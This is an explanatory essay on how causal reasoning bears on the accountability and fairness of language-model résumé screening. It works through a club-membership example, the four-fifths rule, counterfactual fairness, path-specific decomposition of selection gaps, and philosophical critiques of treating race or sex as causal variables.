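# Causal reasoning and the accountability of language-model decisions

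## What "cause" means in a screening decision

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Employers use these models to sort job applications. The models rely on statistical patterns, and a pattern that helps predict who will do well at a job may have nothing to do with why people do well at it. Causal reasoning distinguishes what brings about an outcome from what is merely correlated with it.

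Researchers disagree about how far causal reasoning can make a model's decisions about people accountable. Some hold that nobody can properly answer for such a decision unless it rests on causes. Critics doubt that the causal definitions of fairness are sound. Others would experiment on the model itself by changing its input and observing its output. The word "cause" has more than one meaning in these arguments, and résumé screening is a convenient case for distinguishing them.

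### From résumé to score

An employer, or a software vendor working for one, writes a prompt, the text given to the model. It contains the job description, the text of a résumé and an instruction, for example to give a score from 1 to 10 and a short reason. The model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. This process produces both the score and the reason. The employer then ranks the applicants by score and interviews those at the top, or rejects everyone below a cut-off.

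The score and the reason are separate outputs. If the prompt puts the score first, the model has already written it by the time it writes the reason. If the reason comes first, it can influence the score, but so can anything in the résumé. Neither order guarantees a faithful explanation, meaning a stated reason that matches what influenced the score.

Some screeners compare applicants with each other instead of scoring each one separately. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) model screening as a choice between two résumés, with the option of choosing neither. They suspect that many organisations screen applications with general-purpose models that haven't been adapted to hiring, though business secrecy prevents reliable estimates. To test such models, they collected 186 job descriptions, generated a résumé that met each job's requirements,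 and then added or removed qualifications so that one résumé in each pair was better by construction. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, picked the better résumé in 96% of pairs. Several of the other eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, did worse, and the models did not reliably choose neither when two candidates had the same qualifications. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, so current ones may well do better.

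Castleman and colleagues divide a candidate's attributes into relevant and irrelevant ones, and they take the relevant ones from the job description. The test therefore relies on the assumption that a qualification is relevant if the employer lists it. It gives no evidence on whether people who have that qualification do the job better.

### What makes the decision accountable

Suppose an applicant receives 4 out of 10 and no interview. The decision is accountable if someone can explain it, the applicant can contest it, the employer can correct it, and somebody answers for it. Whoever explains the score has to identify what in the application produced it. To contest it, the applicant needs grounds, such as the screener misreading the résumé or giving weight to something irrelevant to the work. To correct it, the employer has to rescore the applicant and also change the screener so that the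 same fault doesn't affect later applicants. Answering for the decision means an identifiable person or organisation bears the consequences if it was wrong.

*On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) quotes a European Union expert group that defined procedural fairness as the ability to "contest and seek effective redress" against the decisions of AI systems and of the people who operate them. In the United States, Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows warned that automated screeners can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain, and would ask about any screening device,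 "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

An unexplained reason and an irrelevant reason are different faults. An employer could know exactly why the screener rejected an applicant, and that reason could still be irrelevant to the job.

### Three questions under one word

In a screening decision, a causal feature is a fact about a person that influences the outcome the employer wants to predict, as training influences the quality of someone's work. A correlational feature is associated with the outcome but doesn't influence it. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, give the example of a degree from a prestigious university. Many successful employees may hold one, so a conventional method would select it as a useful feature, even though their success could come from the skills they acquired. Finding out whether the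 degree itself influences performance requires evidence about workers, which inspecting the screening model can't provide.

Asking what in the input caused the model's score is asking about a computer program. Anyone who can run the model can delete the university's name from a résumé, run the model again and compare the scores. Such experiments are much harder to carry out on people. Binkyte and colleagues point out that nobody can change an applicant's race or gender to measure the effect on a hiring decision. Changing the name at the top of a résumé is easy, but it leaves the applicant's race and gender unchanged.

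Researchers test whether a model can reason about causes in words by giving it written problems about causes and effects and marking its answers. A model could correctly explain that a university's prestige doesn't make anyone better at a job, and still give a higher score to the résumé with the prestigious degree, because answering a question about causes and scoring a résumé are separate tasks.

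The research literature does not always separate the causes of success at work from the causes of a model's score. Moraffah and colleagues discuss the degree example, which is about success at work, under the same heading as methods that set one input of a neural network to a chosen value and measure the average change in its output. Those methods identify the inputs that affect a model's output. If the model has learned to reward prestige, they will correctly identify prestige as a cause of the score, which gives the employer an accurate explanation of a bad decision.

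Their formal definition of a causal feature is also wider than the everyday one. It includes every variable in what statisticians call the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, because together these hold all the information that the variables contain about the outcome. A bonus paid for good work would qualify. It is excellent evidence that the work was good, but it did not cause that quality and does not yet exist at the time of hiring.

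### The vocabulary of causal graphs

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. Each variable also has an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and unmeasured background factors. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) define an intervention on a variable X, written do(X = x), as replacing its equation with a fixed value x and leaving every other equation unchanged. Informally, X causes Y if at least two different interventions on X lead to different probability distributions for Y. They concede that this definition is circular, because interventions cannot be defined without causal concepts, and they treat intervention as a basic notion, much as geometry treats points and lines.

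A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even when neither influences the other. Binkyte and colleagues imagine an employer whom applicants suspect of favouring conservatives. In their example, wealth makes people more likely to hold conservative views and pays for the education and training that get them hired. Conservatives would then get more offers even if the employer ignored politics, and a plain comparison of hiring rates would wrongly suggest discrimination.

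A mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973. Loftus and colleagues recount that about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. Within each department the rates for men and women were about the same, but women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. The choice of department was a mediator, because sex influenced it and it influenced the chance of admission. A causal graph shows this path but not whether it was fair. The researchers who first analysed the figures blamed socialisation and education for steering women towards crowded and poorly funded fields.

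A proxy is a feature that carries information about whether someone belongs to a protected group. The law forbids discrimination based on the attributes that define these groups, such as sex or race. Names and addresses are the usual examples of proxies. Binkyte and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a mediator that an employer cannot justify using. In their hiring example, a home address is a proxy, while a record of community service, which also varies with political views, is an "explaining variable" because it provides information about suitability for the job. Under the broader definition, both are proxies, and whether an employer may rely on them is a separate question.

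### A club that does nothing

Suppose half of the applicants for a job have had relevant training (T). Applicants with training perform well with probability 0.7, and those without it with probability 0.3. Belonging to a certain club (C) has no effect on performance, but 80% of trained applicants belong and only 20% of untrained applicants do. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from training to performance and another from training to membership, so training confounds the relationship between membership and performance.

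Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework Loftus and colleagues adopt, sorts questions about such a system into three levels. Association questions concern what we can infer about one variable from another. Intervention questions concern what would happen if someone set a variable to a new value. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to the same person had something been different.

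At the level of association, the club is informative. Since half of all applicants have training, 80% of the members are trained people and 20% are not, and among non-members the shares are reversed. The chance of good performance in each case is an average of 0.7 and 0.3, weighted by those shares:

P(good | C) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(good | no C) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

An employer who knew nothing else about the applicants would do well to prefer members.

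Now suppose that somebody enrols every applicant in the club. Enrolment trains no one, so half of the new membership has training and half does not:

P(good | do(C)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5

Closing the club also gives 0.5. Conditioning on membership and intervening on it both average 0.7 and 0.3, and differ only in the weights. Conditioning uses the share of trained people among members, while intervening uses their share among all applicants. By contrast, training everyone would raise the rate of good performance to 0.7, and training no one would lower it to 0.3.

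If a model learned from past hires who belonged to the club and did well, it might pass members and reject everyone else. Deleting the club from a member's résumé would then turn a pass into a rejection. Membership would be a cause of the score but not of job performance. The same model might still correctly calculate the answer, 0.5, if given the figures above as a written exercise.

### Two groups and the four-fifths rule

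Now suppose the applicants fall into two equally large groups, 1 and 0, with the same share of trained people in each. In group 1, 90% of trained people and 30% of untrained people belong to the club, compared with 70% and 10% in group 0. Across both groups the rates are still 80% and 20%, so the earlier calculations still hold. The numbers for 1,000 applicants are as follows.

| | Trained members | Trained non-members | Untrained members | Untrained non-members |
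|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 225 | 25 | 75 | 175 |
| Group 0 | 175 | 75 | 25 | 225 |

Screening on the club selects 300 of the 500 people in group 1, or 60%, and 200 of the 500 in group 0, or 40%. The ratio of group 0's rate to group 1's is 0.67. Screening on training selects 250 people from each group, so the ratio is 1.

The screener needs no information about anyone's group to produce the gap. Club membership does provide some, since 60% of members come from group 1, and in that sense it is a proxy. Removing names, sex and race from the résumés would change nothing. The club test mainly harms qualified people in group 0, where it excludes 75 trained applicants, compared with 25 in group 1. It also leaves the employer worse off, because about 310 of the 500 people selected will perform well, compared with 350 if the employer had selected on training.

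A less obvious distortion appears among the people who pass. Training and group both influence who passes, so passing is a common effect, or "collider". Selecting on a common effect can create a correlation between its causes. Here, 87.5% of those who pass from group 0 have training, against 75% from group 1, although the groups started out equal. Anyone who studied only the people who passed would wrongly conclude that group 0 as a whole was better trained.

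Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the EEOC's regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group. If the two groups differ in one of these attributes, selection rates of 60% and 40% fall below the 80% threshold because their ratio is 0.67. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it comes from a handful of applicants or if special recruiting has made the pool unusual.

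An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it. One accepted form of evidence is data showing that the procedure is "predictive of or significantly correlated with" important elements of job performance. The club would have a good chance of passing, because its correlation with good performance in the example is 0.24, which a study of a few hundred workers would normally detect. The correlation for training is 0.40. The regulations also direct employers who have two substantially equally valid procedures to use the one with the lesser adverse impact, and training has both the higher correlation and the lesser impact. But an employer who never looked for an alternative could have a reasonable statistical case for using the club, even though it has no effect on performance.

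These provisions belong to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how they might apply to selection tools that use AI. In June, the US Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional, though still in effect. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio remains a convenient measure of unequal selection whatever its legal standing.

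### What would have happened to this applicant

Everything so far concerns rates, but a rejected applicant is more likely to want an answer about one case. For example, a trained person in group 0 whom the screener rejected for not belonging to the club might ask whether they would have passed as a member of group 1.

The figures given do not determine the chance that the rejected applicant would have passed in group 1. Suppose that everyone has a fixed degree of sociability, and that among trained people the most sociable 90% join in group 1 and the most sociable 70% in group 0. The rejected applicant must then be among the least sociable 30%. Two thirds of that band would have joined in group 1, so the chance of passing would have been about 67%. Suppose instead that joining depends on chance circumstances that are independent between the two groups. Then staying out in group 0 is no evidence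 about what the applicant would have done in group 1, and the chance is 90%. Both accounts imply the same membership rates, even in any experiment that assigned people to groups at random. Loftus and colleagues state the general result that different sets of equations can give the same predictions for every intervention and still give different answers about counterfactuals, so counterfactual claims rest on assumptions nobody can test. Counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a person's decision would have been the same had their protected attribute been different, is a claim of this kind.

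Counterfactuals about the model's score are easier to check. An auditor with access to the model can add the club to the rejected applicant's résumé, run the model again with the same random seed, and see what score the edited résumé would have received.

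## The case for basing decisions on causes

An auditor who adds the club to a résumé and sees the score rise has learned how the screener works, but still needs a reason to call the result a fault. Advocates of causal methods offer such reasons. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that fairness, privacy and accuracy often conflict. Fairness requires the output to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, but using any feature that helps prediction improves accuracy, even if the attribute has influenced that feature. A developer who suppresses everything connected with the attribute therefore loses useful information. With a causal graph, the developer can block the paths that seem unfair and keep the rest.

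They mean this to apply to language models as well as simpler ones. Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality for Large Language Models*, likewise attribute language models' biased and false answers to the correlations they learn from text. In hiring, the case for basing decisions on causes depends on what a rejected applicant can contest, how applicants react once they know the rule, and how a gap between groups arises.

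### Something to dispute or change

Suppose a screener rejects an applicant for lack of training, and the employer believes that training improves the work. The applicant can reply that the screener missed a course on the résumé, or that this job doesn't need the training. If neither is true, the applicant can take a course and apply again. Each of these responses is relevant to how well the applicant would do the job.

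Now suppose the screener rejects the applicant for not belonging to the club. The applicant can still correct a mistake about membership. But proving that the club teaches nothing wouldn't refute the employer, whose only claim is that members do better on average, which is true. Joining the club would get the applicant past the screener without making them any better at the work.

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, an earlier version of the position paper, connect explanation to accountability because people need to be able to evaluate an output to challenge it. They also recommend "causal recourse", advice to a rejected person about what to change. Such advice needs a causal graph because changing one thing can change others. For example, an untrained person in group 0 who took the training would raise their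 chance of joining the club from 10% to 70%, and so might pass even the club screener. Editing the résumé one line at a time would not reveal this effect.

A program that scores defendants can work well in general and still be wrong about one of them. In their 2022 paper, Binkyte and colleagues describe what happens in court when nobody can name the cause of a score. In one of their cases, *Loomis*, a defendant challenged COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. By their account, reverse-engineering the program was hardly possible, so the court relied on general expert opinion about how well it worked.

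This argument assumes that the stated reason is faithful, since an applicant who disputes a reason that played no part in the score is wasting effort. It also assumes that a person can dispute or change the cause. Age, for example, may influence performance in some jobs, but applicants can't act on it.

### What applicants do once they know the rule

Employers want applicants to respond to a hiring rule by becoming better at the job. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company whose screener rewards contributions to open-source projects, where volunteers write programs that anyone may use. Once applicants learn this, some contribute more. The company gets better engineers if contributing makes people more skilled, but if skilled people tend to contribute more and learn nothing from it, applicants will have longer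 lists of contributions without being better engineers.

Miller and colleagues call the first response improvement and the second gaming. They measure the improvement that a rule encourages as a difference between two averages:

I = average outcome after people adapt to the rule − average outcome before

The rule encourages improvement if I is above zero and gaming otherwise. In the club example, I = 0 if the employer rewards membership and everyone joins. If the employer rewards training and everyone trains, I = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

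Their main theorem is that finding rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as finding the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. The proof assumes a procedure that takes the data and how hard each feature is for people to change, and either returns a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. Suppose we know which variables in a graph are linked, but not the directions of the links. For a link between V and W, let W be the outcome, and suppose people can change V without effort but can't change anything else. If V influences W, some rule will lead people to improve W, and the procedure returns one. If W influences V, changing V doesn't affect W, and the procedure reports that no such rule exists. Using the procedure once for each link therefore reveals the direction of every arrow. Observational data alone generally can't reveal these directions, so no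 procedure can generally find rules that encourage improvement from observational data alone.

The proof requires that, for every arrow, some change in the cause raises the effect on average. This condition fails if, for example, a course helps half its students and harms the other half equally. Miller and colleagues say they have not shown that the problem is unsolvable, because experiments can establish the direction of an arrow. And since the theorem concerns a procedure that works in every case, one employer could still find a good rule by luck. But plausible guesses do go wrong, and Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality did not make them more productive.

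Checking whether a rule uses causal features is also not enough. Miller and colleagues construct a case in which a rule rewards only an effect of good performance, yet people improve, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier for them than changing the effect alone. Something similar would happen if the club charged a high fee and waived it for anyone who took the training. The employer needs to know the causal graph, what people can change, and how difficult or expensive those changes are.

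Later researchers have used applicants' reactions to learn which features are causal. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes a method that retrains a model after each batch of people has adapted to it and learns from how they changed. Each new rule then works somewhat like an experiment, but an employer would have to hire people and observe their work to learn anything from it.

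A language model screening résumés reads only a description of an applicant's training, and an applicant can falsely list a course as easily as a club. Rewarding causes such as training therefore discourages gaming only if somebody checks that the résumé is true.

### Equal rates, different mechanisms

Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, describe a hypothetical program that decides which teachers a school system should fire. Teachers suspect that it penalises those who start the year with weak students, but it fires 5.8% of teachers whether their students start weak or strong. The neighbourhood is a confounder. In rich areas, 80% of classes start strong, and in poor areas, 80% start weak. Among teachers with weak classes, the program fires 25% in rich areas, where such classes are few, and only 1% in poor areas. If every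 teacher had a weak class, it would fire 13% of them, and if every teacher had a strong class, it would fire about 4.4%.

A statistician could find this bias by comparing the teachers within each neighbourhood, without mentioning causes. Loftus and colleagues reply that people who choose which variables to hold fixed are often already reasoning about causes, and would do better to state their assumptions.

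Sometimes no statistical comparison can show whether a score is fair. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) constructs two sets of equations that produce exactly the same joint distribution of group, features, outcome and best predictive score. In one, the group influences a feature, the feature influences the outcome, and the score depends only on that feature. In the other, the score depends directly on the group. Anyone who accepts the feature as legitimate would call the first score fair and the second unfair, but every statistic calculated from the data is the same for both. The equations must be finely balanced to produce such an exact match, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the balance can arise naturally when people design predictors.

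In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) argue that the difference matters in law because discrimination claims concern mechanisms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and one counterfactual test is whether a similar person outside the protected group would have been treated the same way. Disparate impact concerns a neutral practice with unequal results, and the claimant must show that the practice caused the disparity, as the US Supreme Court held in a 2015 housing case. The employer may then defend the practice as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim represent disparate treatment as the direct arrow from the attribute to the decision, and disparate impact as the other paths, except those that business necessity excuses. This assumes that what a court means by a cause corresponds to an arrow in a graph.

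### The same person in another group

Counterfactual fairness turns the question about a similar person into a formula. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, write A for the protected attribute, X for the other observed features and Ŷ for the decision. A decision rule is counterfactually fair if, for every person with A = a and X = x, every possible decision y and every alternative value a′,

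P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ(a′) is the decision the person would have received if an intervention had set A to a′. Both sides describe the same person, who in fact belongs to group a. The calculation has three steps: infer the person's unmeasured background factors from what is known about them, set A to a′, and use the equations to work out the consequences, including the decision.

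The club screener fails this test because the trained applicant it rejected in group 0 would have had at least a 67% chance of passing in group 1, under either account of why people join.

Screening on training passes the test because, in the example, the group has no influence on training. Kusner and colleagues prove that any rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute doesn't influence, directly or through other variables. But if training centres had turned away people from group 0, screening on training would generally fail, even though training improves performance. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence, and hold that even the true outcome is an unfair basis for a decision if the attribute influenced it. They also mention variants that allow influence along chosen paths. The arguments for causes can therefore conflict, because rewarding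 training encourages people to improve but may also pass on an earlier injustice.

Removing the protected attribute from the data can make matters worse. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sees only the car's colour will overcharge people of that race. An insurer that also knows the driver's race can allow for the difference in taste and, if the relationships are linear, charge for aggressiveness alone. Club membership is similar evidence. Members from group 0 are more likely to have training than those from group 1, so a screener that knew the group could interpret membership more accurately, but it would be using a protected attribute, which the law on disparate treatment forbids.

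Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades. They judged that race and sex had influenced both the entrance-exam scores and the earlier grades, so a fair rule could not use any observed feature directly. They therefore inferred an unobserved quantity, such as the student's "knowledge", and predicted from that. The typical error was 5% to 6% larger than when they predicted from all the data. The result doesn't show that they had isolated knowledge, because they assumed the causal model.

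### Proxies and resolving variables

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid imagining a person of another race or sex, and intervene on features such as names and addresses. They call such a feature a proxy if the protected attribute influences it and it should not affect the decision. A score R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

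The club screener completely fails the condition if the club counts as a proxy, because setting membership to "yes" passes everyone and setting it to "no" passes nobody. A screener that uses training meets the condition, whatever the training centres' history.

Hiding a proxy from a model doesn't always remove the proxy's influence. Suppose an applicant's address, coded as a number P, affects their years of local work experience X, and each unit of P adds β years. A model that uses X is then influenced by the address even if it never sees it. In the linear case, the developer can remove this influence by scoring people on X − βP. This requires giving the model the address and knowing its causal effect, β. An ordinary regression of experience on address may misestimate β if the protected attribute affects both.

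Kilbertus and colleagues call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, which makes it the opposite of a proxy. Their example is department choice at Berkeley. On what they call the sceptical view, every path from the attribute to the decision is objectionable unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The two views give different results for any variable that nobody has classified, and the mathematics doesn't determine how to classify it.

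### Splitting the gap

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, divide a gap in decisions between two groups according to the paths that produce it. The direct effect follows the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision. The indirect effect passes through mediators, such as club membership. The spurious effect comes from confounders that affect both the attribute and the decision.

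Write "adv" for the advantaged group, "dis" for the disadvantaged group and W for the mediators. Then

P(pass | dis) − P(pass | adv) = SE + IE − DE

SE = P(pass(adv) | dis) − P(pass | adv)

IE = P(pass(adv, W(dis)) | dis) − P(pass(adv) | dis)

DE = P(pass(adv, W(dis)) | dis) − P(pass | dis)

The formula moves from the advantaged group's pass rate to the disadvantaged group's in three steps. The first step replaces the advantaged group's members with people from the disadvantaged group, but has them live and be judged as if they were advantaged. Any change in the pass rate is the spurious effect (SE). The second step gives the mediators the values they would really have had for these people, which adds the indirect effect (IE). In the third step, the screener treats them as members of their own group, which subtracts the direct effect (DE). DE has a minus sign because it measures what they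 would gain if the screener treated them as advantaged.

The table applies these steps to the club screener, with group 1 as the advantaged group. The second row assumes that the groups differ by religion, and that the region where people grow up affects both their religion and their access to training. As a result, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have training. In the third row, training is equal again, but the employer closes the gap by also passing a random third of the non-members in group 0.

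| | Group 1's pass rate | Group 0's people, with group 1's club habits and treatment | Group 0's people and club habits, with group 1's treatment | Group 0's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Unequal training | 66% | 54% | 34% | 34% |
| Random extra passes | 60% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

In the original example, the whole gap of 20 percentage points is indirect and runs through the club. With unequal training, the gap is 32 points, of which 12 are spurious and 20 indirect. An employer could defend the 12 points because the job needs training and the groups differ in it, but would have no such defence for the 20.

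With the random extra passes, the two groups have equal selection rates, so an audit of those rates would find nothing. But the indirect effect lowers group 0's selection rate by 20 points, and a direct preference offsets this by passing different people. On average, the screener still rejects 50 of the 250 trained people in group 0, compared with 25 of the 250 in group 1. Zhang and Bareinboim found the same pattern in a simulation, where direct and indirect effects of about 80 points each cancelled out and left a gap of less than one point.

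### What the advocates concede

All these methods require someone to supply a causal graph. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that experts' graphs can be subjective, that algorithms that infer graphs from data depend on assumptions and are sensitive to noise, and that a wrong graph can make a developer block the wrong paths. They illustrate their case with artificial data on hospital readmissions, where a causal model did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. That model had the correct graph because they had generated the data from that graph, and they present the result as a proof of concept.

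They also accept that ordinary statistics may be enough for a developer with a single aim and a fixed dataset. A graph doesn't resolve disagreements about values either, since people may agree that a feature is causal and still think it unfair to use.

Even with the right graph, the data may not determine the answer. Zhang and Bareinboim can calculate all three effects from ordinary records if no unmeasured variable confounds the relationships, but otherwise they may need experiments. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a review of fairness requirements, says that the more finely a measure divides people, the more likely it is to need assumptions beyond the data. When the data can't establish a single value, partial identification means working out a range of values that fit them. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies the three-way split to scores that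 predict reoffending.

In the example with unequal training, the split between indirect and spurious effects depends on the causal graph. The 12 points counted as spurious because the region influenced both religion and training. If the training centres had instead turned away people from group 0, training would be a mediator and all 32 points would be indirect. An employer whose records show only each applicant's group, training, club membership and result would have the same figures in both cases.

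## The case against causal definitions of fairness

Even an employer who knew the right causal graph would face objections to the definitions built on it. Some critics doubt that sex or race can be a variable in such a graph. Others have proved that decision rules satisfying the definitions usually lead to worse results than other available rules. Two researchers at New York University argue that counterfactual fairness amounts to little more than selecting the same share of each group.

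### Is sex separate from its effects?

In the usual graph of the Berkeley case, arrows run from sex to choice of department, from department to admission, and from sex directly to admission. Splitting a gap into direct and indirect effects assumes modularity, which means that someone could change one of these mechanisms without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex and race.

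The argument relies on a distinction between causal and constitutive relations. A cause comes before its effect, and the two exist independently, as when a thrown rock breaks a window. A constitutive relation holds at a single time and makes something the kind of thing it is. August is part of summer in the northern hemisphere by definition, so it doesn't cause summer. Similarly, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If a chemist removes one hydrogen atom, the remainder isn't water, so the chemist can't use it to learn how water behaves without that atom.

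Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to religion. A researcher might draw "Catholic" as a variable with arrows to Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility, then ask how being Catholic affects some decision other than through those two variables. An individual Catholic can skip Mass and reject papal infallibility, but the graph is supposed to describe what being Catholic does in general. If every Catholic gave up Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, a modular graph would imply that "Catholic" kept its meaning and all its other effects, whereas Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it would have become a different category.

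They think the same of sex. In our society, more men than women apply to mathematics departments, and people associate mathematics with men. On the constitutive view, such facts are part of what it is to be a man or a woman in our society. So if we ask how Berkeley would treat women if they applied to the same departments as men, we are asking about a society in which sex means something else. The answer may not show whether admissions are discriminatory in our own society.

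Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the facts a causal graph treats as indirect effects of sex are what make the direct effect discriminatory. They are answering a possible defense of the graphs, that sex is simply a bodily trait and everything else is its effect. Their example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the special wrongness of sex discrimination because nothing else in people's lives depends on their earlobes. It would acquire that wrongness if schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics.

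In the club example, the screener is never given anyone's group, and the three-way split gives a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of 20 percentage points. If joining such clubs is part of what belonging to group 1 means, a screener that rewards club membership is already acting on the group, and the direct effect of zero is misleading. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave the question of whether acting on the group in this way is wrong to moral theory.

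Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, consider sentences such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." They argue that nobody can say whether such a sentence is true without first saying what race is. Racial sceptics hold that races don't exist, which leaves nothing to change. Constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and some of them keep the concept to fight injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race in this sense can vary separately from the injustice. Nora's race can readily be changed while the rest of her stays the same only if race is a biological attribute, a view they regard as scientifically outdated.

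Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which imagined world should count. If Nora weren't Latina, she might or might not have grown up on the same street. The counterfactual about her can be true or false depending on which version is chosen, and they see no neutral way to choose. They don't reject all such counterfactuals, but they ask developers to state and defend their view of race before using one.

### Changing the signal, or the circumstances

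Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. Randomising the names on job applications, for example, changes how an employer perceives an applicant's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people don't agree on what they perceive as race either.

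The reply is stronger than the critics allow when a language model screens résumés. The model receives only text, and replacing one name with another is a precise operation whatever race turns out to be. An auditor still needs some account of race to explain why treating two names differently is racial discrimination, but the difference in treatment is itself a fact about the model. The reply is a much weaker defense of counterfactual fairness, because that definition also covers how a different race would have changed the applicant's schooling, work and clubs, and replacing the name leaves those unchanged.

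Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid changing anyone's race by using backtracking counterfactuals. They suppose that the outcome had been different and work backwards to the starting conditions that would explain it, keeping every equation in the causal model the same. An ordinary counterfactual would replace an equation, such as the one for the applicant's group. Loftus also helped introduce counterfactual fairness.

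The analyst first chooses which background factors could have been different for this person and how likely each alternative is. The analyst then infers the alternative background factors from that choice, what is known about the person, and the imagined outcome. The unchanged equations give the person's other features.

Bynum and colleagues give a hiring example in which an employer offers a job to everyone in the majority group, but only to those in the minority whose qualifications exceed a threshold. Half of each group is above it. A minority applicant could get an offer only with qualifications above the threshold, while a majority applicant could get one with any qualifications, and half the time they would be below it. Bynum and colleagues call this a difference in opportunity, and they can measure it without asking what anyone would have been like in the other group.

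The club screener shows a similar difference if sociability determines who joins, because a trained person in group 0 has to be more sociable to pass than a trained person in group 1.

This method answers the objection to intervening on race, since it needs neither an intervention nor modularity. But it still needs a causal model and a decision about which features count as opportunity. Bynum and colleagues simulated a case in which age-related circumstances had affected one of two job qualifications. When they counted that qualification as part of people's opportunity, no model met their standard of equal opportunity for individuals, and even random selection would have failed. When they stopped counting it, models that ignored both the qualification and age-related circumstances could meet the standard. Choosing the features therefore still involves the moral question of which inequalities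 an employer may accept.

Backtracking also doesn't help with the counterfactual test for disparate treatment, because it holds the applicant's group fixed and so can't show how the applicant would have been treated as a member of another group.

### Rules that everyone would reject

Suppose that these problems have a solution and that everyone agrees on the graph. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, ask what happens when a college follows the causal definitions. They imagine decision-makers who all want more graduates and who may also want more students from an under-represented group. The value of admitting an applicant with features x is

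u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × g(x)

where g(x) is 1 if the applicant belongs to the under-represented group and 0 otherwise. Each decision-maker has their own λ, which is zero or more and expresses how much they care about diversity. One admissions policy strongly dominates another if every one of these people prefers it and it stays within the same limit on places.

Decision-makers with different values of λ still agree on how to rank applicants within a group. If a policy rejects a stronger applicant and admits a weaker one from the same group, they would all prefer to swap the two. A policy that no other policy dominates must therefore set a cut-off for each group and admit the applicants above it.

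Causal definitions rarely allow such cut-offs. Counterfactual equalised odds, for example, has two conditions. The college must admit the same share of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and it must also do so among applicants who would not. Once the college sets a cut-off for one group, the first condition determines the cut-off for the other, and the number of places then fixes both. The second condition therefore holds only by coincidence.

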